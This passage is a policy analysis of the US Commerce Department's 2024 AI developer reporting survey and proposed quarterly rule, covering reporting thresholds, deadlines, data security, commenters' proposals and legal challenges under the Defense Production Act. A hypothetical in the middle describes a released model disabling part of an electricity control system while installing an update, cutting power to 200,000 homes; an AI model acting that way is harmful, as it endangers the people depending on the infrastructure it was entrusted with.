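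The survey's format may also have been a problem. SIIA wanted companies to be able to give "more open-ended, explanatory responses" to some questions. BIS uses drop-down menus and check boxes throughout its surveys and minimizes open-ended questions, which it considers slow to answer and not very informative. This format works better for reporting how many welders a shipyard employs than for describing safeguards, which a developer may build partly into the model and partly into the product around it.

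Companies may also have counted operations differently. SIIA noted that, since the initial survey, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, had agreed on proposed principles for measuring training compute, and it wanted BIS to adopt them. In its September proposal, BIS specified how to count one common calculation, a multiplication followed by an addition, but did not attribute that change to the survey.

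The survey probably left out models trained mainly on biological data. The order set a much lower reporting threshold for these models, but in September 2024 BIS was still planning to cover them in "a separate survey". The list BIS gave OMB in 2025 includes no such survey, so BIS had apparently not sent one by then, and these models may never have been reported.

### Who answered, and who used the answers

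At least some companies replied. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that it had "collected information" through the survey, and it referred to "companies that completed the survey". Neither phrase establishes that every recipient answered, or answered fully. Even for compulsory surveys, BIS assumes a response rate of 75 percent when it calculates their cost. With at most 15 companies above the thresholds, a single missing reply could leave out one of the most important developers.

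The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has mentioned the survey in at least three public documents: the proposed rule, the press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), and the 2025 filing. It did not name a recipient in any of them, or disclose how many companies it had surveyed, when their answers were due, how many had replied, or what it had learned. In the press release, BIS called the exercise a "pilot survey", which suggests that it used the survey to prepare the rule. Stanford HAI had found no further conclusive evidence of implementation by 31 May 2024.

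BIS normally delivers a final report within 12 to 18 months of the request for a survey. If that time is counted from the day BIS sent the AI survey, the report would have been due between January and July 2025. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. BIS listed the AI assessment as "conducted" in its 2025 filing but did not say whether it had produced a report.

BIS may not have been able to make much use of detailed technical answers in early 2024. For fiscal year 2025, which began that October, it asked Congress for another $5.6 million and three new positions to carry out section 4.2, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Export Administration*. Part of the money was for technical expertise and tools for analysing the industry, so BIS was still seeking funds for that expertise after it had sent the survey.

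The US AI Safety Institute, set up within NIST to test advanced models, was an obvious place to send the answers. BIS could have shared them, since the institute was also part of the Commerce Department and BIS's promise of confidentiality did not prevent sharing within the government, but this does not show that it did. Stanford HAI took the appointment of the institute's leaders in February 2024 as a sign that Commerce was working on the reporting requirement. The appointment is weak evidence, since the institute had plenty of other work and BIS did not mention the institute in any of the three documents.

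The rules for sharing were also unclear to outside experts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supported the reporting requirement in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), but asked BIS for guidelines on sharing the information inside and outside the agency.

### What the secrecy protected, and what it cost

The answers would have been valuable to a foreign intelligence service because a complete set could have included the locations of large clusters, companies' training plans and a description of how each company protected its model weights. Representative Nancy Mace raised this danger at a hearing on 21 March 2024, published as the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, that the order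 could create a "target list" for spies and hackers, and asked how the government would protect the data. All four witnesses came from think tanks, so nobody from Commerce was there to answer.

The companies shared this reasonable concern. SIIA warned against encrypting an email attachment and then sending the password in another email, because anyone who broke into the mailbox would get both. SIIA called this a "practice", which suggests some companies had submitted their January answers that way. It also wanted BIS to keep the information in an isolated system with tight access controls.

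SIIA and CCIA also wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to promise clearly that it would not release the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets anyone request federal records. BIS had made that promise to chip companies in its *U.S. Microelectronics Industry Survey and Assessment Overview*. In the AI proposal, it promised to treat the information as confidential under section 705 but did not mention FOIA exemptions.

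At least one group tried to use FOIA to learn more about the order. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, sent two requests to Commerce and NIST in November 2023 for records on how they were implementing it, according to its *Complaint* (2024). It sued in January after nearly two months without a response. In Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024), dated the day BIS sent the survey, the group said it wanted to know why the administration had invoked emergency powers. The lawsuit was therefore about the decision to use the Act, and the companies had not yet given BIS any answers that a court could release.

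BIS usually compromises by publishing only combined figures, but this works badly for an industry with very few companies. If BIS publishes that two companies plan a total of five training runs, each can subtract its own and learn the other's number. So BIS had a good reason to publish few or no figures.

People outside government cannot judge whether the reports were complete or useful, or check Buchanan's claim that companies had to report their safety tests in much more detail than they published. In January 2024, Omri Weinberg of the software security company DoControl questioned how well self-reporting would work and suggested that reports from cloud providers might be more reliable.

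Even an honest answer could have been of little use if it omitted the test conditions. In an uplift study, for example, researchers compare how well people plan a biological attack with and without a model's help. METR recommended that BIS ask for the results of such studies, along with the types of question, the time allowed, the participants' experience, and whether the developer had trained the model not to refuse harmful requests. Without that last detail, a finding of no uplift might only mean that the model had refused to help.

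The confidentiality rule only partly explains why BIS said so little about the AI survey. The rule protects information that companies give the government, which a blank questionnaire does not contain. BIS could have released the questions and the number of companies that answered them without revealing anything about a particular model. For its microelectronics survey, it disclosed that roughly 1,000 organisations would take part. Publishing the AI questions would have let outsiders check whether BIS had asked for the kind of detail METR wanted.

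## The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey required a single response, and only from companies BIS had selected. In September BIS proposed adding a section to its survey regulations, 15 CFR 702.7, that would have required companies to report every quarter without being asked. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, said in a press release that the rule would build on the bureau's "long history" of defense industrial base surveys (BIS, 2024). But as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* points out, the existing regulations required no one to report until BIS issued a survey.

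### Who had to report, and what triggered a notice

The proposal applied to "covered U.S. persons", which BIS defined in the Federal Register as US citizens, permanent residents, any individual in the United States, and entities organised under US law, including their foreign branches. A developer's duty to report therefore depended on its legal status rather than the location of its chips. A California company that rented a cluster in Norway would have had to report a large run there, whereas a foreign company that rented one in Texas generally would not have, although the cluster's US owner would have had to report the hardware. The definition doesn't mention foreign subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities, so a US company that trained its models through one might have argued that it had nothing to report.

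A covered person had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to do so within six months:

- conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations for any AI model
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a computing cluster above a set speed and network capacity

The words "any AI model" made the trigger simpler than the order's definition, because a company only had to count operations, not predict what its model could do. Even counting could be difficult, because the proposal described training as any process by which a model learns from data, without specifying whether stages months apart belong to the same run. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is above the threshold, but neither stage is. The trade association CCIA (2024) complained that the definition was unclear and wanted BIS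 to list the activities that did not count.

For clusters, BIS kept the order's limit of 10^20 operations per second but changed its other conditions. The order had covered machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter" with connections of more than 100 gigabits per second. The proposal raised the connection speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the reference to a single data centre, so a cluster spread over neighbouring buildings could count if the links between them were fast enough. Nvidia's standard network cards ran at 400 gigabits per second for the H100 generation and 200 for the previous one, so the higher speed requirement excluded many older clusters.

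BIS also specified that owners should calculate performance "without sparsity". Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and Nvidia advertises the H100 at twice its normal speed for models arranged to take advantage of this, but large training runs seldom use the feature. Excluding the doubled figure kept the limit at about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit operations; including it would have halved the limit. Like the order, the proposal did not specify whether to count 16-bit or 8-bit operations.

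BIS left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that supported the rule, pointed out in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* that the word "primarily" in the order's definition would have caused a problem in that survey. If "primarily" means a simple majority, the definition covers a model whose training data is 60 percent biological but not one at 40 percent, even if the second model trained on twice as much data overall and therefore on a third more biological data. Encode Justice suggested either a stated percentage or a limit on the total quantity of biological data, and acknowledged that both were imperfect.

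### Notices, questions and deadlines

Notices would be due by email on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each would have to list the activities planned for the next six months, so the April notice would cover the period to 15 October. According to the proposal's introduction, BIS also wanted information about activities during the quarter that had just ended. Because notices were due every three months, a run planned well in advance would first be reported between three and six months before it started.

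After a company filed a notice, BIS would send it questions, and the company would have 30 calendar days to answer all of them. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it, and BIS could send it back as many times as necessary. When BIS asked for clarification of an earlier answer, the company would have seven days to respond, though it could ask for more time. The proposal set no deadlines for BIS.

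A company that stopped doing anything reportable would still have to confirm this each quarter for seven quarters. After that, it would not have to file again until it had a new run or cluster to report. Without these confirmations, BIS could not easily have distinguished a company that had given up large models from one that had forgotten to file. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting From Companies*, another law firm's summary, warned that a company that failed to notify BIS could face compulsory production of the information, criminal prosecution or both.

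BIS's questions had to address four topics. Three came almost word for word from the order: training activities and the security around them, the ownership and protection of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth was "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS listed this topic as a requirement of the order, but section 4.2(a) does not contain it. BIS could also ask about other topics. LawAI, a law and AI research institute, contrasted this with the voluntary commitments, under which companies chose what to share and when.

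The four topics did not include computing clusters, although the order required owners to report each cluster's location and computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, recommended adding clusters as a fifth topic (MIRI, 2024).

### BIS's reasons for asking

BIS had to connect the rule to the national defense, and it did so by citing the needs of defense suppliers. It argued in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. Its evidence of current use was mostly company announcements, such as one by Shield AI about flying a Kratos drone with AI. For the much larger, general-purpose models that the rule covered, BIS relied on what they "could" do once suppliers built them into their products.

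The proposed rule then gave a separate reason for collecting each kind of information. It said the government needed to know which companies were developing the models, or had the hardware to do so, to decide whether to stimulate development or support particular types of model. Ordinary industrial surveys have a similar purpose.

BIS wanted information on training and testing because a product built on an unpredictable model could cause accidents, and the military often works with little margin for error. Officials would use the answers to judge which models defense suppliers could rely on. The questions about cybersecurity were meant to help the government identify which models were secure enough to put into important products, since an enemy might disable or manipulate them.

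BIS gave a different reason for collecting results on dangerous capabilities. It argued that foreign adversaries or terrorists might use a commercial model to develop weapons, and that the government had to prepare the defense industrial base for that, perhaps by investing in countermeasures or making sure that companies had adequate safeguards against theft. Under this rationale, a model matters as a threat even if no defense supplier ever buys it. This differs considerably from the rationale for counting counterfeit circuit boards, and opponents of the rule concentrated on it.

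In its press release, BIS described the information as vital to ensuring that the technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but neither the proposal nor the order contained such standards.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and it recognised that the main threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". On that basis it certified that the rule would not significantly affect small businesses. It expected the number of companies to grow but thought that updates to the thresholds might limit the growth, which would require the Secretary to raise them.

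### One developer's year

The following table shows how the process could have worked for a hypothetical US developer with one large training run. The four quarterly dates and the time allowed for each answer come from the proposal. The other dates are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | The company notifies BIS that it will acquire a large cluster in March and begin a 90-day run on 1 June. |
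| 22 January | BIS sends questions. Answers are due by 21 February. |
| 3 March | BIS finds the answers incomplete. The company has until 17 March to resubmit them. |
| 24 March | BIS asks for clarification. Answers are due by 31 March. |
| 15 April | The company's next notice lists the new cluster and the planned run. |
| 1 June | The run begins. |
| 15 July | The company reports that the run is under way. |
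| 30 August | The run ends. |
| 20 September | The company finishes its red-team tests and releases the model. |
| 15 October | The company reports the completed run. |
| 22 October | BIS asks for the test results. Answers are due by 21 November. |

BIS learns of the run 137 days before it starts, which is enough warning to ask how the company will protect it. The first round of questions and answers takes 68 of the 90 days between the January and April notices, so a company whose answers raised concerns would be corresponding with BIS almost continuously.

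BIS receives the test results on 21 November, two months after the model's public release and much too late to affect it. It could have asked about testing in July, but the answers would have been due before the run ended and the final tests began. The proposal did not require companies to report when they released a model, which they could do at any point in the reporting cycle.

If the company trained no more large models and acquired no more clusters, it would send its first "nothing to report" notice the following January and its seventh 18 months later, in July.

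### A run between two notices

Suppose that on 15 April the same company has its cluster but no plans for a run. On 16 April it decides to train a model and starts the next day. A cluster just large enough to be reportable, at 40 percent utilisation, reaches 10^26 operations in 29 days, so the run ends on 16 May. The company does not have to tell BIS until 15 July, 60 days later. If BIS sends questions a week after that, the answers are due on 21 August, 97 days after the run ended.

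Larger runs also fit between the notices. The April and July notices are 91 days apart, long enough for the same cluster to perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. A cluster ten times as fast would reach the threshold in about three days.

Companies have to collect data and reserve thousands of chips before they pre-train a large model, so most such runs would have appeared in an earlier notice. The gap is more plausible for a long period of reinforcement learning on an existing model, which a company might start when an experiment goes unexpectedly well. Companies could also evade the reporting requirement, because it depends on what a company "plans" and the proposal doesn't define that word. A company could treat a run as tentative until the day after it filed. MIRI warned that the schedule might encourage labs to start risky runs just after a report.

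As a remedy, MIRI proposed that companies file an extra notice within about one business week of deciding on a reportable run that their last notice had not included. In the example above, BIS would have learned of the run by 23 April, more than three weeks before it ended. MIRI also wanted BIS to tie the reporting interval to the typical length of large training runs, and to shorten it if runs became quicker.

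Other safety organisations were more worried about what a company might discover. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) wanted companies to report unexpected dual-use capabilities within a week. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defense. These proposals would alert BIS to a sudden advance in a model it already knew about. They would be less useful for detecting a secret run, since the company would have nothing to report until it noticed such an advance.

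In their *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice and IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, wanted BIS to be able to request reports outside the normal schedule. The response cited press reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model before release. BIS might not have learned of such an episode for two and a half months. The response therefore proposed letting BIS ask questions in the two weeks before or after a large run began, and in the two weeks before a release.

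I think MIRI's proposal is the most useful of these. BIS could already send a survey whenever it wanted, so permission to ask at other times would have added little. But it would not have known when to ask. Requiring the company to give notice solves that problem with one extra email.

The trade associations wanted fewer reports. CCIA and SIIA (2024) proposed reporting every six or 12 months, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted annual reports. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions. If BIS had kept the six-month look-ahead, reports every six months would still have covered the whole year, but a company might have reported a planned run only days before it began. With annual reports, BIS would have had no advance notice of runs planned for the second half of each reporting year. MIRI considered reporting less often than every six months insufficient. The Center for AI Policy's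 *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the proposed quarterly schedule.

### How much work it would have been

BIS estimated that reporting would take 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 83 hours per company each quarter, or roughly two weeks of one person's time. The Chamber asked its members and thought the estimate was too low. It said a report would need contributions from lawyers and from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing power. Split evenly among those five groups, 83 hours is about 17 hours each, including any time spent on corrections.

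The associations are probably right that the estimate is too low, since describing the security of a training run in enough detail to satisfy BIS could easily take one team more than 17 hours. But even ten times BIS's figure would be less than the work of two full-time employees per company. The Center for AI Policy considered compliance costs minimal compared with the cost of developing large models or running the clusters. SIIA also worried about start-ups, but a start-up that could afford 10^26 operations could probably afford the paperwork.

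CCIA, SIIA and the Chamber raised a better objection, about repeated reporting. They asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster or model that it had already reported and was still using. BIS wrote in its introduction that a company with no changes could send a simple notice saying so, but the text of the regulation allowed a short notice only if the company had no reportable activities. CCIA wanted BIS to let companies just confirm that a reported model or cluster was still operating, which would have saved them work at no loss to the government.

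### What BIS should ask, and whether to believe the answers

METR found a similar mismatch in the requirements on red-team testing. BIS's introduction repeated the four subjects from the order's interim list of tests, from biological weapons to self-replication. The regulation itself required only results from "relevant AI red-team testing". BIS could still have asked about the four subjects, but METR wanted them in the binding text, along with a reference to NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of models.

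METR also spotted a drafting error carried over from the order. Companies had to describe what they had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps someone make a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

Industry was more concerned about how open-ended the questions might become. CCIA wanted BIS to develop the standard questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult again before changing it. SIIA wanted BIS to collect only records "narrowly tailored" to national defense. The Center for AI Policy, which strongly supported the rule, also wanted a clearer description of the information BIS required. Encode Justice saw BIS's freedom to change the questions as an advantage, because a fixed list would soon become outdated.

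The associations' concern was reasonable given what others were asking for. MIRI's suggested questions covered electricity contracts, sales of used hardware, background checks, employees who had recently left, shutdown procedures, and forecasts of future capabilities. Answers to some of these would help officials a great deal in an emergency. But BIS could have added any of them under the topic of "other information" without another round of public comment. Publishing a standard questionnaire and revising it once or twice a year would have met most of the objections while leaving BIS free to adapt.

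The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that questions about the "ownership and possession" of weights suit open-source projects badly. Contributors may work informally and in several countries, and it may be unclear who owns the result. The Center also wanted thresholds based on performance. Its point about possession is correct for any model whose weights are public, because nobody can list everyone who has downloaded them. The concern about informal contributors is less persuasive for a training run of 10^26 operations, because the company or institution that pays for the run could file the report.

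Several safety organisations doubted that companies' own reports would be enough. Chaudhry wanted BIS to receive the raw data from red-team tests, including anomalous results, because an average can hide one very dangerous answer. Chaudhry also wanted BIS to receive anonymous profiles of the testers, listing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer. Testers who know little about biology might find no biological risk because they did not know what to ask.

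Chaudhry, Palisade Research and IAPS proposed a way for employees to contact BIS directly. Palisade Research also proposed quarterly interviews with staff from different teams and a short summary form that officials without technical training could understand. Chaudhry also proposed a registry of large collections of chips, supported by reports from chip makers and data centres, so that BIS could compare a developer's account with records from other companies. The proposed rule gave BIS no routine way to discover false answers, although it could reject incomplete ones. These measures address that weakness, but they would have cost more than the proposed notices.

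### Sending and storing the reports

Even a bare notice could reveal when a company planned to train its next model, and companies would have sent it to an ordinary government email address. METR recommended end-to-end encryption so that only authorised BIS staff could read the messages, and said BIS could publish a key for companies to use. The Center for AI Policy preferred an encrypted file-sharing platform. SIIA pointed to a web portal that the government's cybersecurity agency already used to collect security declarations from software suppliers. CCIA wanted BIS to explain its security measures in the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the other associations asked for an exemption from public records requests.

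Commenters disagreed more about who should see the reports after BIS received them. MIRI proposed several levels of secrecy. BIS would give the tightest protection to the location of model weights, cybersecurity details and any secret training methods, but could share test results with the US AI Safety Institute. IAPS suggested tagging reports by subject so that BIS could send them to the agencies that needed them. The isolated system that SIIA wanted would have made such sharing harder. MIRI's proposal seems the most practical, because a test result that reveals a new biological risk is of little use unless government biologists can see it.

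### If the model fails after release

Suppose the model from the worked year is released on schedule and the company answers BIS's questions by 21 November. On 5 December the model, which is managing software for an electricity company, disables part of the control system while installing an update, and 200,000 homes lose power. Investigators ask BIS for everything it has on the model.

The file would contain the company's notices and its answers to BIS. If the company had answered fully, investigators could find out:

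- when it planned and carried out the training run
- how it protected the training process from interference
- who owned and possessed the weights, and how they were protected
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company did about the results
- anything else that BIS had happened to ask about safety and reliability

The red-team results might be valuable because one of the subjects in BIS's introduction was the use of software or tools to influence real events, which is roughly what went wrong. If the company had tested for this and seen the model disable a simulated control system, the file could show that it knew of the danger. The file might instead show that the company had never run such a test.

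But the investigators could not rerun the model, because the rule did not require the company to hand over the model's weights. The rule also did not require the training datasets, which might reveal whether the model had learned from faulty or malicious examples. The file would have no training logs and no checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. If investigators had a series of checkpoints, they could test them to look for when the behaviour first appeared. They would also need records of the electricity company's instructions to the model and the commands the model issued, which were outside the four topics.

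BIS could have asked for some of this material under its broad fourth topic, and could demand it after the blackout, but by then the company might have deleted it. Section 705 lets the government require "the keeping of such records" as well as their production. BIS quoted those words in the Federal Register but did not use the power, and Section 702.7 contained no duty to preserve weights, data, logs or checkpoints for any length of time. MIRI came closest to raising the problem when it suggested asking cluster operators how long they kept their activity logs, but a company could answer truthfully and still delete the logs after a week.

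The proposal did not require companies to report incidents either. Chaudhry's one-week deadline covered unexpected dual-use capabilities, so it might not have applied to the blackout, which could have been an ordinary mistake. The company's next notice would be due on 15 January, 41 days after the power went out. If the company had no large training runs or new clusters to declare, the correct filing under the regulation's text would be an affirmation of no applicable activities.

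## The dispute over whether the Act allowed it

BIS could require companies to answer its questions only if Congress had authorized it to do so. An executive order mostly instructs officials. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explained in November 2023 that such an order can bind a private company only where the Constitution or an act of Congress authorizes the president to do so. The firm left open whether the Defense Production Act gave Biden that authority.

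The order cited the Act without naming a section. In a 2024 LawAI working paper, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues concluded that the order relied on section 705. Its demand for "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's wording, and Secretary Raimondo had called the exercise a survey. No court ruled on whether section 705 gave enough authority for the order.

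### The case for the government

The government could begin its argument with the sentence in section 705 on industry studies. AI developers are part of US industry, and Bullock and colleagues found that the Commerce Department published an assessment of the American AI sector in August 1994. That assessment is a helpful precedent for surveying the AI sector, but not for asking about biological weapons.

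The government then had to connect AI models to national defense, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. A model that can find and exploit software flaws is an obvious danger to power grids and telephone networks. Bullock and colleagues add that a White House science council put "safe and/or secure AI" on its 2022 list of technologies that could matter to national security. A court could treat that list only as evidence, because it is not part of the Act.

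Morrison Foerster pointed to another part of the definition, which covers emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law. Under that law, preparedness includes measures to prepare for a hazard to civilians or reduce its effects. Testing whether a chatbot helps people make a pathogen fits that description reasonably well.

The fullest argument against the order is *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra, 2025), a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. Mehra reads the Stafford Act as mostly about tangible things such as stockpiles, warning systems and firefighting, but also quotes a passage on "monitoring for specific dangers of special weapons", which seems to support the government's case.

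Safety testing also had to count as part of an industry's capabilities. Bullock and colleagues argue that it is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They cite a 2018 BIS study of the suppliers of the C-17, a military transport plane, which included more than ten pages on the suppliers' spending on physical security and cybersecurity. The study is a strong precedent for asking AI developers how they protect their weights. It is a weaker one for asking for red-team results, because it examined the suppliers' own security, while red-team tests often examine what a stranger could do with the finished product.

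The government could also argue, correctly, that asking questions is milder than directing production, which the Act plainly allows. But each power in the Act has its own conditions, so a company can still object to a demand for information that falls outside section 705.

Court rulings on official inquiries are more helpful. In *United States v. Morton Salt*, decided seven months before Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring companies to file reports with the Federal Trade Commission. The Court required only that the agency have authority to inquire, that the demand be reasonably definite, and that the information be relevant. It was willing to uphold the demand even if it came from "nothing more than official curiosity". But the Commission was checking whether companies were obeying an existing order, whereas BIS had no AI safety rules to enforce.

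### Production, shortages and safety

The most common objection was that the Act exists to get things made. Twenty Republican state attorneys general, led by Utah's, made this argument to Raimondo in February 2024. According to the Utah Attorney General, they said the president may order the production of materials for military defense but may not "supervise the development of this emerging technology". Fox News reported that the letter accepted a power to encourage AI production. The states were responding to a NIST consultation on other parts of the order, which did not ask for views on the reporting requirement.

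The states describe the Act too narrowly. Levin (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes in his testimony *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* that the federal disaster agency issued 515 priority-rated orders and contracts after the 2017 hurricanes, for things like housing and electrical repairs. And section 705 has never been a power to order production.

The government had been sending compulsory surveys for almost 40 years, but some critics in Congress seemed not to know about them. At the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability hearing in March 2024, Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, replied, "Not that I am aware of." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute,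 which promotes emerging technologies, didn't know of an earlier example either.

Chilson later put the point better, saying the government had never applied the Act "for a regulatory purpose" like this one. Another witness, Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, said the order made developers submit to "government-run red teaming", but Section 4.2 required them only to report their own tests.

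Chilson mainly argued that nothing was in short supply, because the United States led the world in AI and the White House, if anything, seemed worried about an oversupply. Mehra makes the same argument and puts the AI market's revenue at more than $214 billion in the year after the order.

This objection is based on a condition that belongs to a different power in the Act. The president must find that a material is scarce before controlling its distribution in the civilian market, but needs no such finding to conduct a survey under section 705. Requiring one would be odd, because one purpose of a survey is to find out whether there is a problem. The Navy, for example, did not know how many counterfeit parts it had until BIS conducted a survey. Models reliable enough for a weapons system can also be scarce even when AI models in general are plentiful.

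Critics also complained that there was no emergency. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing and called the order's use of the Act "illegal", pointed out that the country was not at war. The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, an opinion piece by two staff members of Americans for Prosperity and its foundation, made the same argument. As Bullock and colleagues reply, section 705 does not require an emergency.

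The objection about product safety is much stronger. Mehra concedes that section 705 is worded broadly, but points out that it ties the president's discretion to "the enforcement or administration" of the Act. On this view, BIS has to show how an answer would help the government use one of the Act's powers. Mehra thinks the reports would have been more useful for designing future AI regulation than for producing or protecting anything the military needs.

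Mehra draws a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 case about President Clinton's order on federal contractors. The appeals court discussed the need for a "nexus", or close connection, between a president's order and the purposes of the statute behind it. The test is sensible, although the court struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with labor law, not because it failed this test.

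Mehra also cites *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills. It shows that courts will check a president's claims of authority. But Truman relied mainly on his inherent powers as president, while Biden could at least point to a statute about demanding information.

BIS partly addressed the nexus in its proposed rule, writing that the reports would help the government decide whether to stimulate AI development and whether to invest in countermeasures, both of which Title III can fund. This is a good reason to ask about computing capacity, but a weaker reason to ask for a detailed account of how a developer decided that its chatbot was safe.

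The administration's publicity would have made the rule harder to defend in court. Buchanan had said companies needed to "meet that bar" on safety before release, and BIS had referred to "stringent standards" in its press release. A company's lawyers would have quoted both as evidence that the real aim was to regulate products. Government lawyers would have asked the court to look at the reasons in the rule itself, which were more closely tied to defense suppliers.

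Mehra's brief overstates the case when it says the reporting requirement rested on vague concerns about ethics, transparency and bias. The passages it quotes come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle, while Section 4.2 was about security, reliability and dangerous capabilities. Several witnesses at the hearing feared that handing over test data would chill speech, a First Amendment concern that is separate from what the Act allows.

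### Can a study go on forever?

Bullock and colleagues generally defend the government's position, but they have doubts about reporting "on an ongoing basis", because it made the exercise look more like a permanent institution than a survey. They also quote President George H. W. Bush, who said when he signed amendments to the Act in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business. They acknowledge that this remark has no legal force, and Congress expressly endorsed industry studies in 2003.

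A quarterly report with no end date is hard to describe as a study. The government's better argument is that the report didn't have to be a study, because section 705 says that the president's power "includes" studies, not that it is limited to them. The rest of the section mentions reports, record-keeping and regulations, which all suit a continuing duty. The permanent rule therefore had reasonable support in the text, but it depended on the general language about administering the Act, where the nexus problem is most serious.

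Critics mostly missed another difficulty. Section 705 requires an official to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before it begins. This is straightforward for a single questionnaire, but under the proposed rule BIS could have changed its questions every quarter and asked for "other information" about safety. It would have needed to define the scope again whenever the questions changed significantly. Having the rule expire after two or three years unless BIS renewed it would have helped, because BIS would have had to explain why it still needed the reports.

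### What Congress had not done

Chilson told the hearing that Congress was considering 28 AI bills and that the president could not "skip ahead". Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that none of the 28 had become law and probably none would. He thought the president had an obligation to act on an urgent subject when Congress failed to. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said that Biden had used the Act "in absence of congressional action", and that Congress could solve the problem by legislating.

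Neither side's argument is much use in court, because Congress's failure to pass a new bill can neither expand nor reduce the president's power to ask these questions under the 1950 Act. Connolly made a decent political case for the order, but a government lawyer would have been unwise to repeat it, because it suggests that Congress had yet to grant the authority.

### The major questions doctrine

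Congress's inaction matters more under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress when it claims a power of great economic or political significance. A plausible reading of broad or old language is not enough. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. The Court considered it relevant that the agency had found the power in a little-used provision and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes.

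The opinion piece in The Hill compared Biden's AI order with two of his other policies that the Supreme Court had blocked: a vaccine-or-test requirement for large employers and the cancellation of student loans. The comparison is weak on economic significance. The employer rule covered about 84 million workers, and the loan plan would have cost about $430 billion. Even if AI reporting had taken ten times the 5,000 hours a year that BIS estimated, at $300 an hour it would have cost $15 million a year, far less than the companies spend on a single training run.

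Mehra argues that the cost could still be significant, because companies would need new compliance systems and might release products later. But the rule did not require anyone to delay a release.

The political argument is better, because AI policy was clearly a matter of wide public debate. Mehra counts more than 120 AI bills in Congress and 694 in state legislatures in 2024. A challenger could have presented the reports as the first stage of a licensing system, introduced under a Korean War statute while Congress was still considering AI legislation. The government would have answered that a court should judge the rule BIS actually wrote, which required no licenses. It could also have said that Congress authorized demands for information about as clearly as it could, even if it did not mention AI.

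The doctrine would probably not have defeated the January survey, but it would have posed a moderate risk to the permanent rule. Mehra notes that courts have usually applied it to agency regulations and might or might not extend it to presidential orders. That uncertainty would have made little difference to the rule, because BIS was issuing it as an agency.

Mehra also thinks courts would be more lenient towards an order about foreign threats, because the president has independent powers in foreign affairs. Mehra cites *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on entry from several countries, and expects similar deference if a president made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Part of what BIS proposed was quite close to this, so a narrower rule with a different justification might have satisfied Mehra.

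Mehra's list of lawful uses also includes requiring developers to train models that can counter enemy cyberattacks. Such a requirement would be far more intrusive than a quarterly report, and section 705 could not authorize it.

### Loper Bright

For 40 years, under a rule known as *Chevron* deference, courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute even if they would have chosen another. The Supreme Court ended this deference on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about fishing regulations. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

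The decision came after the January survey and less than three months before BIS proposed its rule. The Act exempts regulations issued under it from much of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, but not from the chapter on judicial review that *Loper Bright* interpreted. So in a lawsuit, BIS would have had to persuade a judge that its reading of "national defense" or "industrial base" was correct, not just reasonable.

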